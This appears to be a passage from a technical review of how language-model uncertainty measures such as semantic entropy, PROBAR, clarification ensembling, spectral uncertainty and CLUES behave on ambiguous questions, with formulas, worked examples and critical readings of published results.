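Goloburda and colleagues are clearly right that no family is best everywhere, but the individual wins are less secure. On questions with several valid answers, the best token-probability measure and the best hybrid were within 0.005 of each other for all three models. The wins for agreement in the bottom row also depend on the metric. For Gemma and Qwen, the winning measure was a count of the different meanings among the samples. When the researchers instead calculated the rank correlation between each measure and correctness, the count was level with semantic entropy for Gemma (both 0.36) and behind it for Qwen (0.33 against 0.36). A count takes only a few values, so many questions get the same score,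 which may make its rejection ratio unstable.

Semantic entropy coped with several valid answers better than the arithmetic would suggest.

| Rejection ratio of semantic entropy | One correct answer | Several valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

It got clearly worse only with Gemma. The near-random scores that Tomov and colleagues reported on questions from the same source came from a different test, of whether entropy shows how far a model's answers are from the full distribution of valid ones. Goloburda and colleagues tested whether entropy shows that an answer is wrong, and they counted any valid answer as correct. The models got 23% to 30% of these questions wrong. Scattered guesses still raise the entropy on such questions, so it is still somewhat useful as a warning, even though it also penalises some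 good answers.

Other measures lost more. *Semantic density* is roughly the share of the sampled probability that lies close in meaning to the answer given. It was the best measure for Llama on single-answer questions, at 0.74, but fell to 0.53 when several answers were valid. Such a drop is expected when every alternative counts as evidence against the chosen answer.

The results for questions with missing details need more careful interpretation. The Jungle Book question has two readings that are easy to list, but "all three of those tournaments" refers to something the user has not mentioned and a model cannot sensibly guess. The researchers therefore counted a response as correct only if the model asked for clarification or declined to answer. Llama did so on 3.5% of these questions, Qwen on 0.7% and Gemma on none. But the researchers had prompted the models to answer in one sentence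 and provide only the answer, which discourages clarifying questions.

Nearly every response to these questions was therefore wrong by definition, and a measure did well if it gave them higher uncertainty scores than the correct answers to complete questions. Stated confidence was the best measure for Qwen and the second best for Gemma. The researchers obtained it by showing the model the question and its answer again and asking for the probability that the answer was correct. On a second reading, a model can detect that "those tournaments" refers to nothing. The same method was among the weakest when several answers were valid, scoring 0.20 to 0.40. Goloburda and colleagues suggest that the method improves with model size, but the three models come from different companies and so differ in more than size.

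### Counting acceptable answers

Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, propose checking whether each answer is acceptable instead of measuring how much the answers differ. Their example is "What is a date?", where one answer might describe a fruit and another a calendar day. Semantic entropy is the same for a model that gives several good definitions and a model that gives equally varied answers, some of them nonsense.

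Their measure, PROBAR, is the probability that the model gives an adequate response, meaning one that is right for some plausible reading. A second model, the judge, looks at each of $n$ sampled answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to question $x$. If $a(x, y_i)$ is 1 when the judge accepts an answer and 0 when it does not, then

$$\text{PROBAR}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(x, y_i)$$

With a perfect judge, the earlier examples would score as follows. High entropy means doubt, while a high PROBAR means confidence.

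| Ten samples | Semantic entropy | PROBAR |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Johansson, 5 Holloway | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| 5 KRAS G12C (right), 5 KRAS G12D (wrong) | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 10 KRAS G12D (wrong) | 0 | 0 |
| 10 Johansson | 0 | 1.0 |

Unlike entropy, PROBAR can separate the top two rows, so it removes the false doubt. It also exposes a mistake that the model makes every time. It does not correct the false confidence in the bottom row, because the judge accepts Johansson for the 2016 film without checking for an answer about the 1967 film.

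Ilia and Aziz tested the measure on four OPT models of 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, which were already old in 2024, and drew ten samples per question. The first of their three tasks was Abg-COQA, in which a model reads a passage and answers questions about it. In one story, a girl's mother finds a red book and later a green one, and the question is "What colour was it?" The second task used 1,070 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. In the third, the model added one word to a text, and they compared its choice with the words that about 40 people had written. They also swapped the texts at random in some cases to create examples where the model should fail.

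PROBAR predicted errors better than entropy, semantic entropy and a form of stated confidence in nearly every comparison. The main exception was the 13-billion-parameter model on AmbigQA. Ilia and Aziz also grouped the answers to 50 Abg-COQA questions by hand to create an ideal version of semantic entropy, and the automatic version of PROBAR still beat it. PROBAR's advantage therefore does not come from mistakes in grouping answers by meaning.

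Part of the advantage probably comes from the judge's knowledge. The judges were 2024 Mistral models with 12 or 22 billion parameters, and the models they judged dated from 2022. PROBAR also won on the unambiguous Abg-COQA questions, where there is no false doubt to remove. Ilia and Aziz attribute this to its ability to catch confident errors, which amounts to using the judge to check facts. Someone with access to a more knowledgeable judge could also have it answer the question directly.

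The comparison may also be a little unfair to semantic entropy. Ilia and Aziz divide it by its maximum for the number of meanings found, so ten answers split evenly between two meanings get a confidence of zero, as do ten answers that all differ in meaning. The score therefore doesn't distinguish two competing answers from general confusion.

The judge agreed with the hand labels for only about 76% of the sampled answers on Abg-COQA. Nobody checked it by hand on AmbigQA, where it had to rely on its own knowledge. AmbigQA was also a weak test of the central idea because the OPT models' answers there differed mostly in wording, leaving little legitimate diversity for PROBAR to account for.

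Ilia and Aziz suggest combining entropy and PROBAR in future work. When entropy is high, a high PROBAR would indicate that the model can produce several valid answers, and a low PROBAR that it is guessing.

### Can the answers show that a question is ambiguous?

Another approach is to keep the uncertainty score but interpret it differently when a question is ambiguous. This requires a program to detect the ambiguity. Ideally, it could do so from the sampled answers alone, since it has already collected them.

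Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, tried this with Google's PaLM model. They distinguish *denotational* uncertainty, about what the question means, from *epistemic* uncertainty, about the answer. For their simplest measures, they sampled ten answers and counted how many matched the model's most likely answer, or how many different answers there were. They also used the probability of the answer and had the model check whether the answer was true.

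None of the measures was much better than guessing at identifying which AmbigQA questions were ambiguous. The best was right 58% of the time, while always answering "ambiguous" would have been right 53% of the time. One explanation Cole and colleagues offer is that almost every question is somewhat ambiguous, so a yes-or-no label reduces a matter of degree to two categories.

Shi, Castellucci and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, got more out of the answers. Their reasoning is that two answers which each appear often suggest two readings, whereas many rare answers suggest confusion. Total entropy mixes these patterns together, so they separate them in four steps:

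1. Give the model a question with some relevant passages and ask it to list every plausible answer.
2. Repeat this several times and count how often each answer appears.
3. Calculate the entropy again and again, each time leaving out answers below a different frequency, and record whether it exceeds various thresholds.
4. Feed these yes-or-no results to a *random forest*, a classifier that takes a vote among many small decision trees.

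The forest learned from only six labelled examples, which the researchers reshuffled and recombined to produce more training data. With Llama 2 70B, it classified 64.6% of questions correctly on ASQA (an extension of AmbigQA), 61.6% on a set of financial questions and 70.8% on Abg-COQA. Asking the same model whether a question was ambiguous gave an accuracy of 47% to 54%, and Cole and colleagues' two counting measures gave 47% to 55%.

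So the pattern of answers contains some information about ambiguity, but the set-up made it easier to find because the passages could contain the competing answers. For "Who is the original artist of Sound of Silence?", one passage was about a Eurovision song by Dami Im and another about a Simon & Garfunkel album. The model also had to list all the answers rather than pick one. A model that always answers "Johansson" from memory gives the forest a single answer with a frequency of 100%, as it would for an unambiguous question.

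Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested how well ambiguous questions can be identified without passages or lists. On AmbigQA, semantic entropy from Llama 3.1 8B distinguished ambiguous from unambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.54, and none of the five other uncertainty measures exceeded 0.55. Using the model's internal activations instead gave 0.71 to 0.73. Very little of the information about ambiguity in those activations shows in how the model's answers vary.

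### Adjusting the score

Staliūnaitė and colleagues use this internal information to correct the uncertainty scores, because entropy predicts errors differently when a question is ambiguous. The error rate rises with entropy on unambiguous questions, but on ambiguous ones it is similar whether entropy is low or high. For ambiguous questions, low entropy therefore understates the chance of error, and high entropy overstates it.

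The system has two parts. A small neural network, the *error predictor*, takes one or more uncertainty scores and estimates whether the answer is wrong. A separate network, the *ambiguity classifier*, estimates the probability $\hat a$ that the question is ambiguous. It learns from labelled questions, so it is not covered by the proof that answers alone cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The researchers combine the two parts in two ways.

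The first uses two error predictors, $E_u$ for unambiguous questions and $E_a$ for ambiguous ones, and weights them by the ambiguity estimate:

$$\hat e = (1-\hat a)\,E_u(s) + \hat a\,E_a(s)$$

Here $s$ stands for the uncertainty scores and $\hat e$ for the predicted error. The second keeps a single error predictor and adds an adjustment to get a rejection score $R$:

$$R = \hat e + \lambda \hat a$$

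The system rejects the answers with the highest $R$ first. A positive $\lambda$ makes it more likely to reject answers to ambiguous questions, and a negative one makes it less likely. For comparison, the researchers also ran both versions with the datasets' true labels in place of $\hat a$.

With Qwen3-14B and semantic entropy as the only score, the two-predictor version raised the rejection ratio from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA. The second version did about as well, at 0.508 and 0.761. These are large gains for an adjustment that needs no further samples.

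The ambiguity classifier was weak. Its AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.73 on AmbigQA and about 0.62 on TriviaQA, depending on the model that answered the questions. The TriviaQA labels came from another language model, which may partly explain the lower figure.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues give the example "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" This could mean the total number of levels (256) or the number before the game stops getting harder (21). The model's answers varied, and the predictor based on semantic entropy alone gave a 73.8% chance of error. After the adjustment, this fell to 0.0%. For "How many lines are there in a sonnet?", which has one correct answer, the adjusted figure was 1.2%.

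Something other than the difference in ambiguity must have changed the corrected system's prediction, although the result looks like false doubt removed. The classifier gave the Pac-Man question an ambiguity of 0.53 and the sonnet question 0.44. The second version's adjustment is proportional to ambiguity, so the sonnet question would get 83% of the Pac-Man question's adjustment. That difference is too small to have turned 74% into zero for one question in particular.

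### Why do predicted labels beat true ones?

With semantic entropy, the true ambiguity labels helped much less than a weak classifier's predictions. They should have helped most if the gains came from knowing which questions are ambiguous. The table gives rejection ratios for Qwen3-14B with the two-predictor version.

| Input to the error predictor | Dataset | No ambiguity information | Predicted ambiguity | True labels |
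|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| Iterative prompting | AmbigQA | 0.014 | 0.078 | 0.058 |
| Iterative prompting | TriviaQA | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |
| All six scores | AmbigQA | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| All six scores | TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label, which is reasonable and fits Cole and colleagues' remark that most questions are somewhat ambiguous. But this does not easily explain the result for iterative prompting on TriviaQA, where true labels made the score slightly worse and predicted ones nearly tripled it.

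More likely, the ambiguity classifier also provides information about which questions are hard. A network given only one uncertainty score can only transform that score, which the ordinary error predictor can already do, so the classifier's large contribution must come from other inputs. The description of the method is inconsistent about these inputs, listing the same uncertainty scores that the error predictor uses in one place and including the model's internal activations in another. The classifier probably does use the activations, because its AUROC on AmbigQA matches theirs and is far above that of any single uncertainty score. Activations are also good at predicting errors directly, as the probes on TruthfulQA showed.

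The results for each kind of question support the same conclusion. True labels let the system shift all the ambiguous questions up or down relative to the rest, but they give it no new information for ranking questions within either group. For semantic entropy on AmbigQA, the ratio stayed at 0.538 within the unambiguous questions and went from 0.296 to 0.295 within the ambiguous ones, so the whole gain from true labels came from comparing one group with the other. With predicted labels, in the second version of the system, the ratio rose to 0.589 within the unambiguous questions and 0.371 within the ambiguous ones. Because all the questions in each group have the same true label, these gains are hard to attribute to detecting ambiguity unless many of those labels are wrong.

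The true-label column is therefore a better estimate of what ambiguity contributes. The gain there is 0.05 on AmbigQA, about half the gain with predicted labels, and 0.03 on TriviaQA, about a quarter. The bottom two rows of the table support this, since predicted ambiguity adds only 0.016 and 0.008 (up to 0.026 with the second version) once the error predictor has all six uncertainty scores. All six scores without any ambiguity information also do better than corrected semantic entropy on both datasets, so someone who only wants to predict errors would gain more from adding the other scores than an ambiguity classifier.

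Qwen3-14B is also a favourable case for the correction, which barely changed the ratios of two other models. For Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA, the two-predictor version with predicted labels moved semantic entropy's ratio from 0.677 to 0.680 on unambiguous questions and left it at 0.463 on ambiguous ones. For a copy of Qwen3-14B trained with Spectrum Tuning, which preserves variety, the overall ratio fell from 0.545 to 0.542. That copy scored higher without correction than the ordinary model did with it, but the ratios are not strictly comparable because the two models make different errors.

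The reported scores may also be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose their networks' settings using the same questions they used for the final results. They acknowledge this and say the practice is common because the official test answers for AmbigQA and TriviaQA are not public.

### What the predictor learns about ambiguous questions

A system can benefit from an ambiguity label in two opposite ways. It can discount disagreement, which corrects false doubt, or it can treat the question as hard and the answer as more likely to be wrong. Both effects exist in these data. By a strict automatic comparison with the reference answers, Qwen3-14B answered 34.6% of the unambiguous AmbigQA questions correctly and 31.5% of the ambiguous ones. On TriviaQA the figures were 74.4% and 66.6%. The ambiguous questions were harder even though matching any one reference counted as correct. A higher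 rejection ratio alone does not show which effect produced it.

The third dataset, NCQA, shows how much the result can depend on the marking. Its questions are all yes-or-no, and some have conflicting evidence, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" For those, both "yes" and "no" count as correct, so Qwen3-14B got every one of them right. The true label therefore reveals how most answers were marked, and using it raised the ratio for semantic entropy from 0.086 to 0.968. With predicted labels, the ratio was 0.533 with two error predictors and −0.545 with the single adjusted one, which is much worse than rejecting answers at random. The researchers advise caution because they had only 234 questions for training and 100 for testing.

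AmbigQA uses the same lenient marking, so an error predictor trained on it learns to treat a repeated "Johansson" as reliable. A better ambiguity classifier would only make the predictor learn this more precisely. The correction can reduce false doubt, but training does not reward it for detecting that "Holloway" is missing.

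## What is gained by sampling readings first and answers second?

If the model always assumes the 2016 film, sampling ten answers to the Jungle Book question will not reveal that "Holloway", the answer for the 1967 film, is missing. Two-stage sampling addresses this by first having one model rewrite the question for each reading it can identify, adding phrases such as "in the 1967 film" and "in the 2016 film". The model under test then answers each version several times, so each answer is recorded with its reading.

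Write $I$ for the reading and $R$ for the answer, after grouping answers with the same meaning. The entropy of all the answers together splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(R) = I(I;R) + H(R \mid I)$$

The first part is the mutual information (also written with an $I$, by convention), which is how much knowing the reading reduces uncertainty about the answer. The second part is the *instability score*, the average entropy of the answers within a single reading. The *ambiguity score*, $H(I)$, is the entropy over the readings. It does not appear in the equation, but the mutual information cannot exceed it.

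### Four cases

Suppose a question has two equally likely readings. The table gives entropy in bits, so an even split between two options scores 1 (the same split scored 0.69 with natural logarithms).

| What the model answers | $H(I)$ | $H(R)$ | $H(R \mid I)$ | $I(I;R)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right actor for each film | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Johansson for both films (collapse of answers) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
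| Either actor at random, whichever the film | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kaa for both films, when asked for the snake's name (shared answer) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Semantic entropy corresponds to $H(R)$, so it gives the same score to the model that knows both actors and the model that guesses. The instability score distinguishes the two, which is the main gain from sampling readings first in cases of false doubt.

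Two-stage sampling can also reveal a collapse of readings. A model that names Johansson ten times when the question doesn't specify the film may still name Holloway when the question mentions 1967. Its figures then match those in the top row, and the mutual information of 1 bit shows that the answer depends on the film.

A collapse of answers produces the same four entropies as a shared answer, so no formula built from them can separate the two cases. Telling the model that is wrong about the 1967 film from the one that is right about everything takes some knowledge of the correct answers. The same applies to a model that swaps the two actors, naming Holloway for 2016 and Johansson for 1967. All its answers are wrong, but its figures are the same as those of the model in the top row.

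A high instability score doesn't always mean that the model lacks knowledge. If a model is asked to name one component of the fire triangle and answers heat, fuel and oxygen equally often, its instability is 1.58 bits, even though all three answers are correct.

### Input clarification ensembling

In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024) use this equation to test for ambiguity. In an ordinary ensemble, several models answer the same question, and the mutual information counts as epistemic uncertainty because the models vary. Hou and colleagues keep one model and vary the question, so they attribute the mutual information to aleatoric uncertainty, specifically ambiguity in the input.

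They treat the remaining entropy, $H(R \mid I)$, as an estimate of the model's epistemic uncertainty, assuming that ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. They acknowledge that this departs from the usual definition. Their caution is justified because the fire triangle example violates the assumption, and because a model that is certain of a wrong answer has no remaining entropy.

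In the main experiment, GPT-3.5 answered 200 questions from AmbigQA, with ten samples at a temperature of 0.5. The researchers also made their own dataset, AmbigInst, from instructions with deliberately obvious ambiguities. The table shows the AUROC for telling ambiguous inputs from clear ones.

| Score | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.549 | 0.660 |
| Asking the model about the ambiguity | 0.550 | 0.579 |
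| Mutual information, generated readings | 0.717 | 0.813 |
| Mutual information, readings from the dataset | 0.898 | 0.967 |

Applying the method again to the rewritten questions gave sharply lower mutual information, as expected if the first round had removed most of the ambiguity. The total entropy over all versions also predicted wrong answers better than semantic entropy did on Natural Questions (0.723 against 0.638), but only slightly better on a set of school mathematics problems (0.897 against 0.882).

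The same method scored below 0.717 in later comparisons. It scored 0.635 and 0.595 on AmbigQA with two newer models in one study and 0.607 with GPT-4 in another, both described below. These studies used different models and prompts, so the drop has no single obvious explanation, but it suggests that the original figure is favourable.

The score also can't detect ambiguity that doesn't affect the model's answers. If a model names Johansson for both films, the mutual information is zero and the method classifies the question as clear.

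### Allowing for degrees of similarity

Hou and colleagues sort answers into groups, so two answers either mean the same thing or do not. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, replace the groups with a graded measure of similarity. Their method, *spectral uncertainty*, converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and calculates how similar each pair of vectors is, with 1 for identical answers. They then use the von Neumann entropy, which comes from quantum physics. For $n$ answers with similarity matrix $K$, it is

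$$H_{VN} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, which add up to 1.

With two answers of similarity $k$, the eigenvalues are $(1+k)/2$ and $(1-k)/2$. Unrelated answers ($k=0$) give an entropy of 0.69 with natural logarithms, the same as two separate groups, and identical answers ($k=1$) give 0. If the similarity is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.33. Semantic entropy would be either 0 or 0.69 for that pair.

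The uncertainty still splits into two parts. Von Neumann entropy is concave, so the entropy of the answers pooled across all readings is never lower than the average entropy within each reading. Walha and colleagues attribute the difference to ambiguity. If the model always answers "The New York Yankees" when asked which team has won the most World Series, and always names the same player when asked which player has, all of the uncertainty comes from the ambiguity.

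GPT-4o generated up to ten readings per question, and the model under test answered each reading ten times. These are the AUROCs for detecting ambiguity.

| Score | AmbigQA, Phi-4 | AmbigQA, Llama 4 Maverick | AmbigInst, Phi-4 | AmbigInst, Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.533 | 0.461 | 0.606 | 0.559 |
| Clarification ensembling | 0.635 | 0.595 | 0.717 | 0.697 |
| Spectral uncertainty | 0.692 | 0.604 | 0.864 | 0.860 |

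The gain was large for the obvious ambiguities in AmbigInst but almost disappeared on AmbigQA with Llama 4 Maverick, the larger model. Total spectral uncertainty also predicted wrong answers on TriviaQA better than semantic entropy did (0.919 against 0.847 with Phi-4). Part of that advantage may come from extra sampling, since semantic entropy used ten answers per question and the two-stage methods could use a hundred. Total spectral uncertainty beat clarification ensembling, which had the same sampling budget, by only about 0.02.

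Walha and colleagues tested the ambiguity part and the total, but did not test whether the remaining part measures missing knowledge. Graded similarity also doesn't help when all the sampled answers are the same, because identical answers have a similarity of 1 whether or not they are correct.

### Which words are ambiguous?

A user can't tell what to change from a single score for the whole question. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) divides the mutual information among the ambiguous phrases. In one example, a man in a suit walks into a bank, and the question is whether he went to deposit money. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a financial institution or a riverbank.

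Suppose the four combinations are equally likely and the answer is "yes" only for a customer at a financial institution. The answers then have 0.81 bits of entropy. Clarifying the man first removes 0.31 bits on average, but clarifying him after the bank removes 0.50. By symmetry, the same is true of the bank. If each phrase got credit for what it removes when clarified last, the credits would add up to 1.00 bits, more than the 0.81 there are to remove. The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff, instead averages what each phrase removes over the possible orders. Each phrase then gets half of the 0.81 bits, or about 0.41.

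In practice, separate estimates of these entropies can be inconsistent, so clarifying a phrase can appear to increase the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues avoid this by sampling answers only for fully clarified versions of the question. They calculate the distributions for partly clarified versions by averaging over those answers, which guarantees that no contribution is negative.

With GPT-4, the new method detected ambiguity on AmbigQA with an AUROC of 0.658, against 0.607 for clarification ensembling. When GPT-5.4 mini answered the questions and grouped the answers, clarification ensembling was slightly better, at 0.646 against 0.636. The new method was clearly better on AmbiEnt, a set of sentence pairs where an ambiguity affects whether one sentence follows from the other. It scored 0.777 there, against 0.554 for clarification ensembling.

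The researchers also gave a simulated user the scores for individual phrases and asked it to clarify the question. The simulated user changed 5.5 words on average, and the entropy fell by 0.04. When it was given a single score from clarification ensembling instead, it changed 6.8 words on average, and the entropy rose by 0.06. Both changes in entropy are small, and lower entropy does not show that the model understood what the user meant.

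### Measuring the spread of rewordings

Some methods look similar but do not connect readings to answers. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Volume*, have a model rewrite a question 20 times and convert the rewritten questions into vectors of length 1. If $V$ is the matrix with these vectors as its columns, the score is essentially

$$\log \det(V^\top V)$$

The determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. For two vectors with a cosine similarity of $k$, it is $1-k^2$, so it shrinks to zero as they become identical. Li and colleagues first reduce the number of dimensions, then add a tiny constant to keep the logarithm finite.

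Li and colleagues measure the spread of the rewritten questions to detect ambiguity, and apply the same formula to 20 sampled answers to detect wrong ones. The method was better at detecting wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.797 on TriviaQA for a small Llama model, against 0.739 for semantic entropy. For ambiguity, its accuracy was 58.0% on CLAMBER, a benchmark of ambiguous queries, and 55.7% on AmbigQA. Both sets were balanced, so guessing would give 50%. The method cannot calculate mutual information or instability because it does not record which answer belongs to which question. Li and colleagues also exclude confidently wrong answers from its scope.

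Paraphrases of a question don't necessarily represent different readings of it. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, measure what they call input ambiguity by asking five paraphrases that preserve the question's meaning and calculating the semantic entropy of the answers. This score predicted Gemma 3 27B's errors on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.761, but it measures sensitivity to wording. Five paraphrases of "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" would all leave the film unspecified, and a model that assumes the 2016 film could name Johansson every time, giving an entropy of zero.

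### CLUES

A 2026 method called CLUES gives separate scores for ambiguity and instability. It is designed for text-to-SQL, which means translating ordinary-language questions into database queries, and its main application is medical records. There, "How many patients had a stroke?" might ask for a count of patients or of recorded events. Separate scores are useful because an ambiguous question should go back to the person who asked it, while unstable queries for a clear question should go to a reviewer.

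CLUES represents the readings and answers as points in a graph, with links that reflect how similar they are. It builds on *kernel language entropy*, which applies von Neumann entropy to a graph of answers. If $W$ contains the strengths of the links and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of each point's total link strength, *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) defines the graph Laplacian as $L = D - W$. The *heat kernel* then smooths the similarities:

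$$K = e^{-\tau L}$$

It works like heat spreading along the links for a time $\tau$. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains that a graph with many disconnected clusters has several large eigenvalues and therefore high entropy, while a fully connected graph has one dominant eigenvalue and low entropy.

Computing the instability score by subtracting graph entropies can give a negative result. This cannot happen with ordinary probabilities, for which $H(R \mid I)$ equals the joint entropy of readings and answers minus $H(I)$. For example, two unrelated readings form two separate clusters, with an entropy of 0.69. If the model gives both readings the same answer, that answer links the clusters, and with enough smoothing the entropy of the whole graph falls to almost zero, so subtraction gives about −0.69. In the clinical tests, 60% of the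 values from subtraction were negative, and the AUROC for predicting errors was 0.461, worse than guessing.

CLUES uses the *Schur complement* instead. The matrix has blocks for similarities among the readings ($K_{II}$), among the answers ($K_{RR}$) and between the two ($K_{IR}$ and $K_{RI}$). The Schur complement is

$$S = K_{RR} - K_{RI}\,K_{II}^{-1}\,K_{IR}$$

The subtracted term is the part of the answers' similarity that the readings account for, much as a regression line accounts for part of the variation in data. The entropy of what remains is the instability score, which cannot be negative. However, this score is no longer the $H(R \mid I)$ of the original equation, so adding it to a mutual information does not give the total.

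CLUES then divides questions into four regimes, using the median of each score as the threshold. The last column comes from a deployment test described below.

| Ambiguity | Instability | Suggested action | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Accept the answer | 8 of 542 (1.5%) |
| High | Low | Ask the user to clarify | 18 of 548 (3.3%) |
| Low | High | Send to a reviewer or improve the model | 21 of 550 (3.8%) |
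| High | High | Send to a reviewer first | 48 of 540 (8.9%) |

By this logic, a model that gives the right actor for each film belongs in the second regime, with high ambiguity and low instability, and it is sensible to ask which film the user means. But a model that names Johansson for both films belongs there too, and asking doesn't help, because a user who specifies the 1967 film still gets Johansson. A question whose readings all have the same answer also falls in this regime, so the user would be asked to clarify unnecessarily.

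### A small worked example

A simplified calculation shows how the instability score could treat these cases. It uses two unrelated readings with three answers each. Links of strength 1 connect each reading to its own answers, and identical answers to each other. The calculation applies the heat kernel to the whole graph with $\tau = 2$, takes the Schur complement and rescales it so that its eigenvalues add up to 1, as von Neumann entropy requires. The highest possible score for six answers is 1.79.

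| Answers | No link between different answers | Links of 0.5 between different answers |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer for each reading, three times | 1.56 | 0.37 |
| The same answer all six times | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Six different answers | 1.41 | 1.44 |

The middle row confirms that when a model's answers collapse into one, they look stable. No choice of links between different answers can change this, because all the answers are the same.

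The top row depends heavily on the links between different answers. With moderate links, the score works as intended, and correct answers score far below random ones. With no links, correct answers score higher than six different guesses, which would be false doubt. The rescaling causes this. Before rescaling, the eigenvalues of the remainder add up to 0.54 for the six guesses and only 0.004 for the correct answers, so the correct answers leave almost nothing to explain. Rescaling divides by the total, which removes that difference and leaves only how evenly the remainder is spread.

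Real similarity scores are graded, so these figures are not a prediction of what CLUES would give the Jungle Book question. Low instability generally goes with correct answers in the published results, but the example shows that this depends on the similarity measure finding some relation between different answers.

### How well CLUES predicts errors

The first tests took questions and their readings from AmbigQA and from SituatedQA, where the answer depends on the time or place. An answer counted as correct only if it was right for the reading that produced it. Pooled across models, the instability score predicted errors better than the entropy of all the answers did, with an AUROC of 0.627 against 0.550 on AmbigQA and 0.641 against 0.567 on SituatedQA. For some individual models, the AUROC stayed near chance.

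Separating the regimes was more informative than these modest scores suggest. Among questions with similarly high answer entropy, accuracy was 56.6% when instability was low and 21.1% when it was high. Semantic entropy alone would not distinguish these two groups, so this is good evidence that recording the reading reduces false doubt.

The clinical test used 109 questions about patient records, five models and four temperatures, for a total of 2,180 cases. Each case had three readings and three database queries per reading. The instability score reached an AUROC of 0.762, against 0.600 for the entropy of all the answers, and was better in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and temperature. Gemini 3 Pro generated the reference queries for the alternative readings. It was also the most accurate of the five models tested, though its accuracy may have been inflated because it supplied those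 references.

Much of the advantage over answer entropy depends on the choice of $\tau$. The developers report the pooled AUROC at several settings.

| $\tau$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of all answers | 0.669 | 0.742 | 0.738 | 0.676 | 0.601 | 0.582 |
| Instability score | 0.675 | 0.746 | 0.764 | 0.765 | 0.762 | 0.760 |

The gain of 0.16 mostly reflects a smoothing setting that favours the instability score over answer entropy. The headline figures match the results at $\tau = 10$, where answer entropy does badly. At $\tau = 2$ the two scores are almost equal, and with each at its best setting, the comparison is 0.765 against 0.742. *Kernel Language Entropy* warns that heavy smoothing drives the entropy to zero and should generally be avoided. The instability score is still clearly less sensitive to this setting, which is useful when there is no labelled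 data for tuning.

The instability score had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.85 with Kimi K2, but only 0.59 to 0.72 with Gemini 3 Pro, the model with the fewest errors. The developers attribute the lower range to errors that were consistent rather than unstable, which is the false confidence expected from the entropy table. Valentin and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming, where two accurate Claude models made unusually consistent errors.

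In the deployment test, a model generated the readings itself, and the evaluation checked only the final answer to the original question. The models were right 95.6% of the time, leaving 95 errors. The instability score, which had outperformed answer entropy in the earlier tests, now had a lower AUROC (0.648 versus 0.687), although the difference was not statistically significant.

The regimes were still of some use. The regime with high ambiguity and high instability contained 25% of the cases and 51% of the errors, about twice as many as a random quarter would. A fair test would compare it with the quarter of cases that have the highest answer entropy, since answer entropy ranked errors at least as well overall. The second regime is less convincing as a reason to ask the user for clarification, because it would trigger a question in 548 cases, 530 of which the model had already answered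 as intended.

Adding retrieved material to the prompt made both correct and wrong answers more stable. For the model GPT-OSS, the median instability of wrong answers fell from 0.296 to 0.025, so a reviewer who relied on the instability score would have had much less reason to check the remaining errors.

### The list of readings sets the limit

All these methods depend on the first stage finding the right readings. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, replacing generated readings with those from the dataset raised the AUROC on AmbigQA from 0.717 to 0.898. Part of this gain may be an artefact, because AmbigQA supplies alternative readings only for questions that its annotators labelled ambiguous. Even so, the gain is much larger than most differences between formulas. CLUES's developers also expect their method to underestimate ambiguity when readings are trivial or redundant, and expect weaker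 models to produce worse readings.

Tang and colleagues count a rewritten question as a valid reading only if it has exactly one correct answer and that answer is also valid for the original question. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" meets the first condition but fails the second. They also treat two rewritten questions with the same answer as equivalent, so ten wordings of the 1967 question don't count as ten readings, and a question whose readings share an answer doesn't count as ambiguous. However, applying this rule requires knowing the correct answers. If someone merged readings because a model answered them alike, a collapse of answers would again look like a shared answer.

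The same researchers directly compared sampling readings first with sampling more answers. They adapted clarification ensembling to produce a set of answers, and compared that set with 50 answers sampled for the original question. They tested both methods on 100 questions, mostly from AmbigQA, whose annotations they had checked and improved. The scores are F1, which penalises both missed and spurious answers, and cover only the valid answers that each model could give when told which reading was meant.

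| Model | 50 answers to the original question | Readings first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33 | 39 |
| Qwen3-30B | 44 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56 | 64 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62 | 78 |

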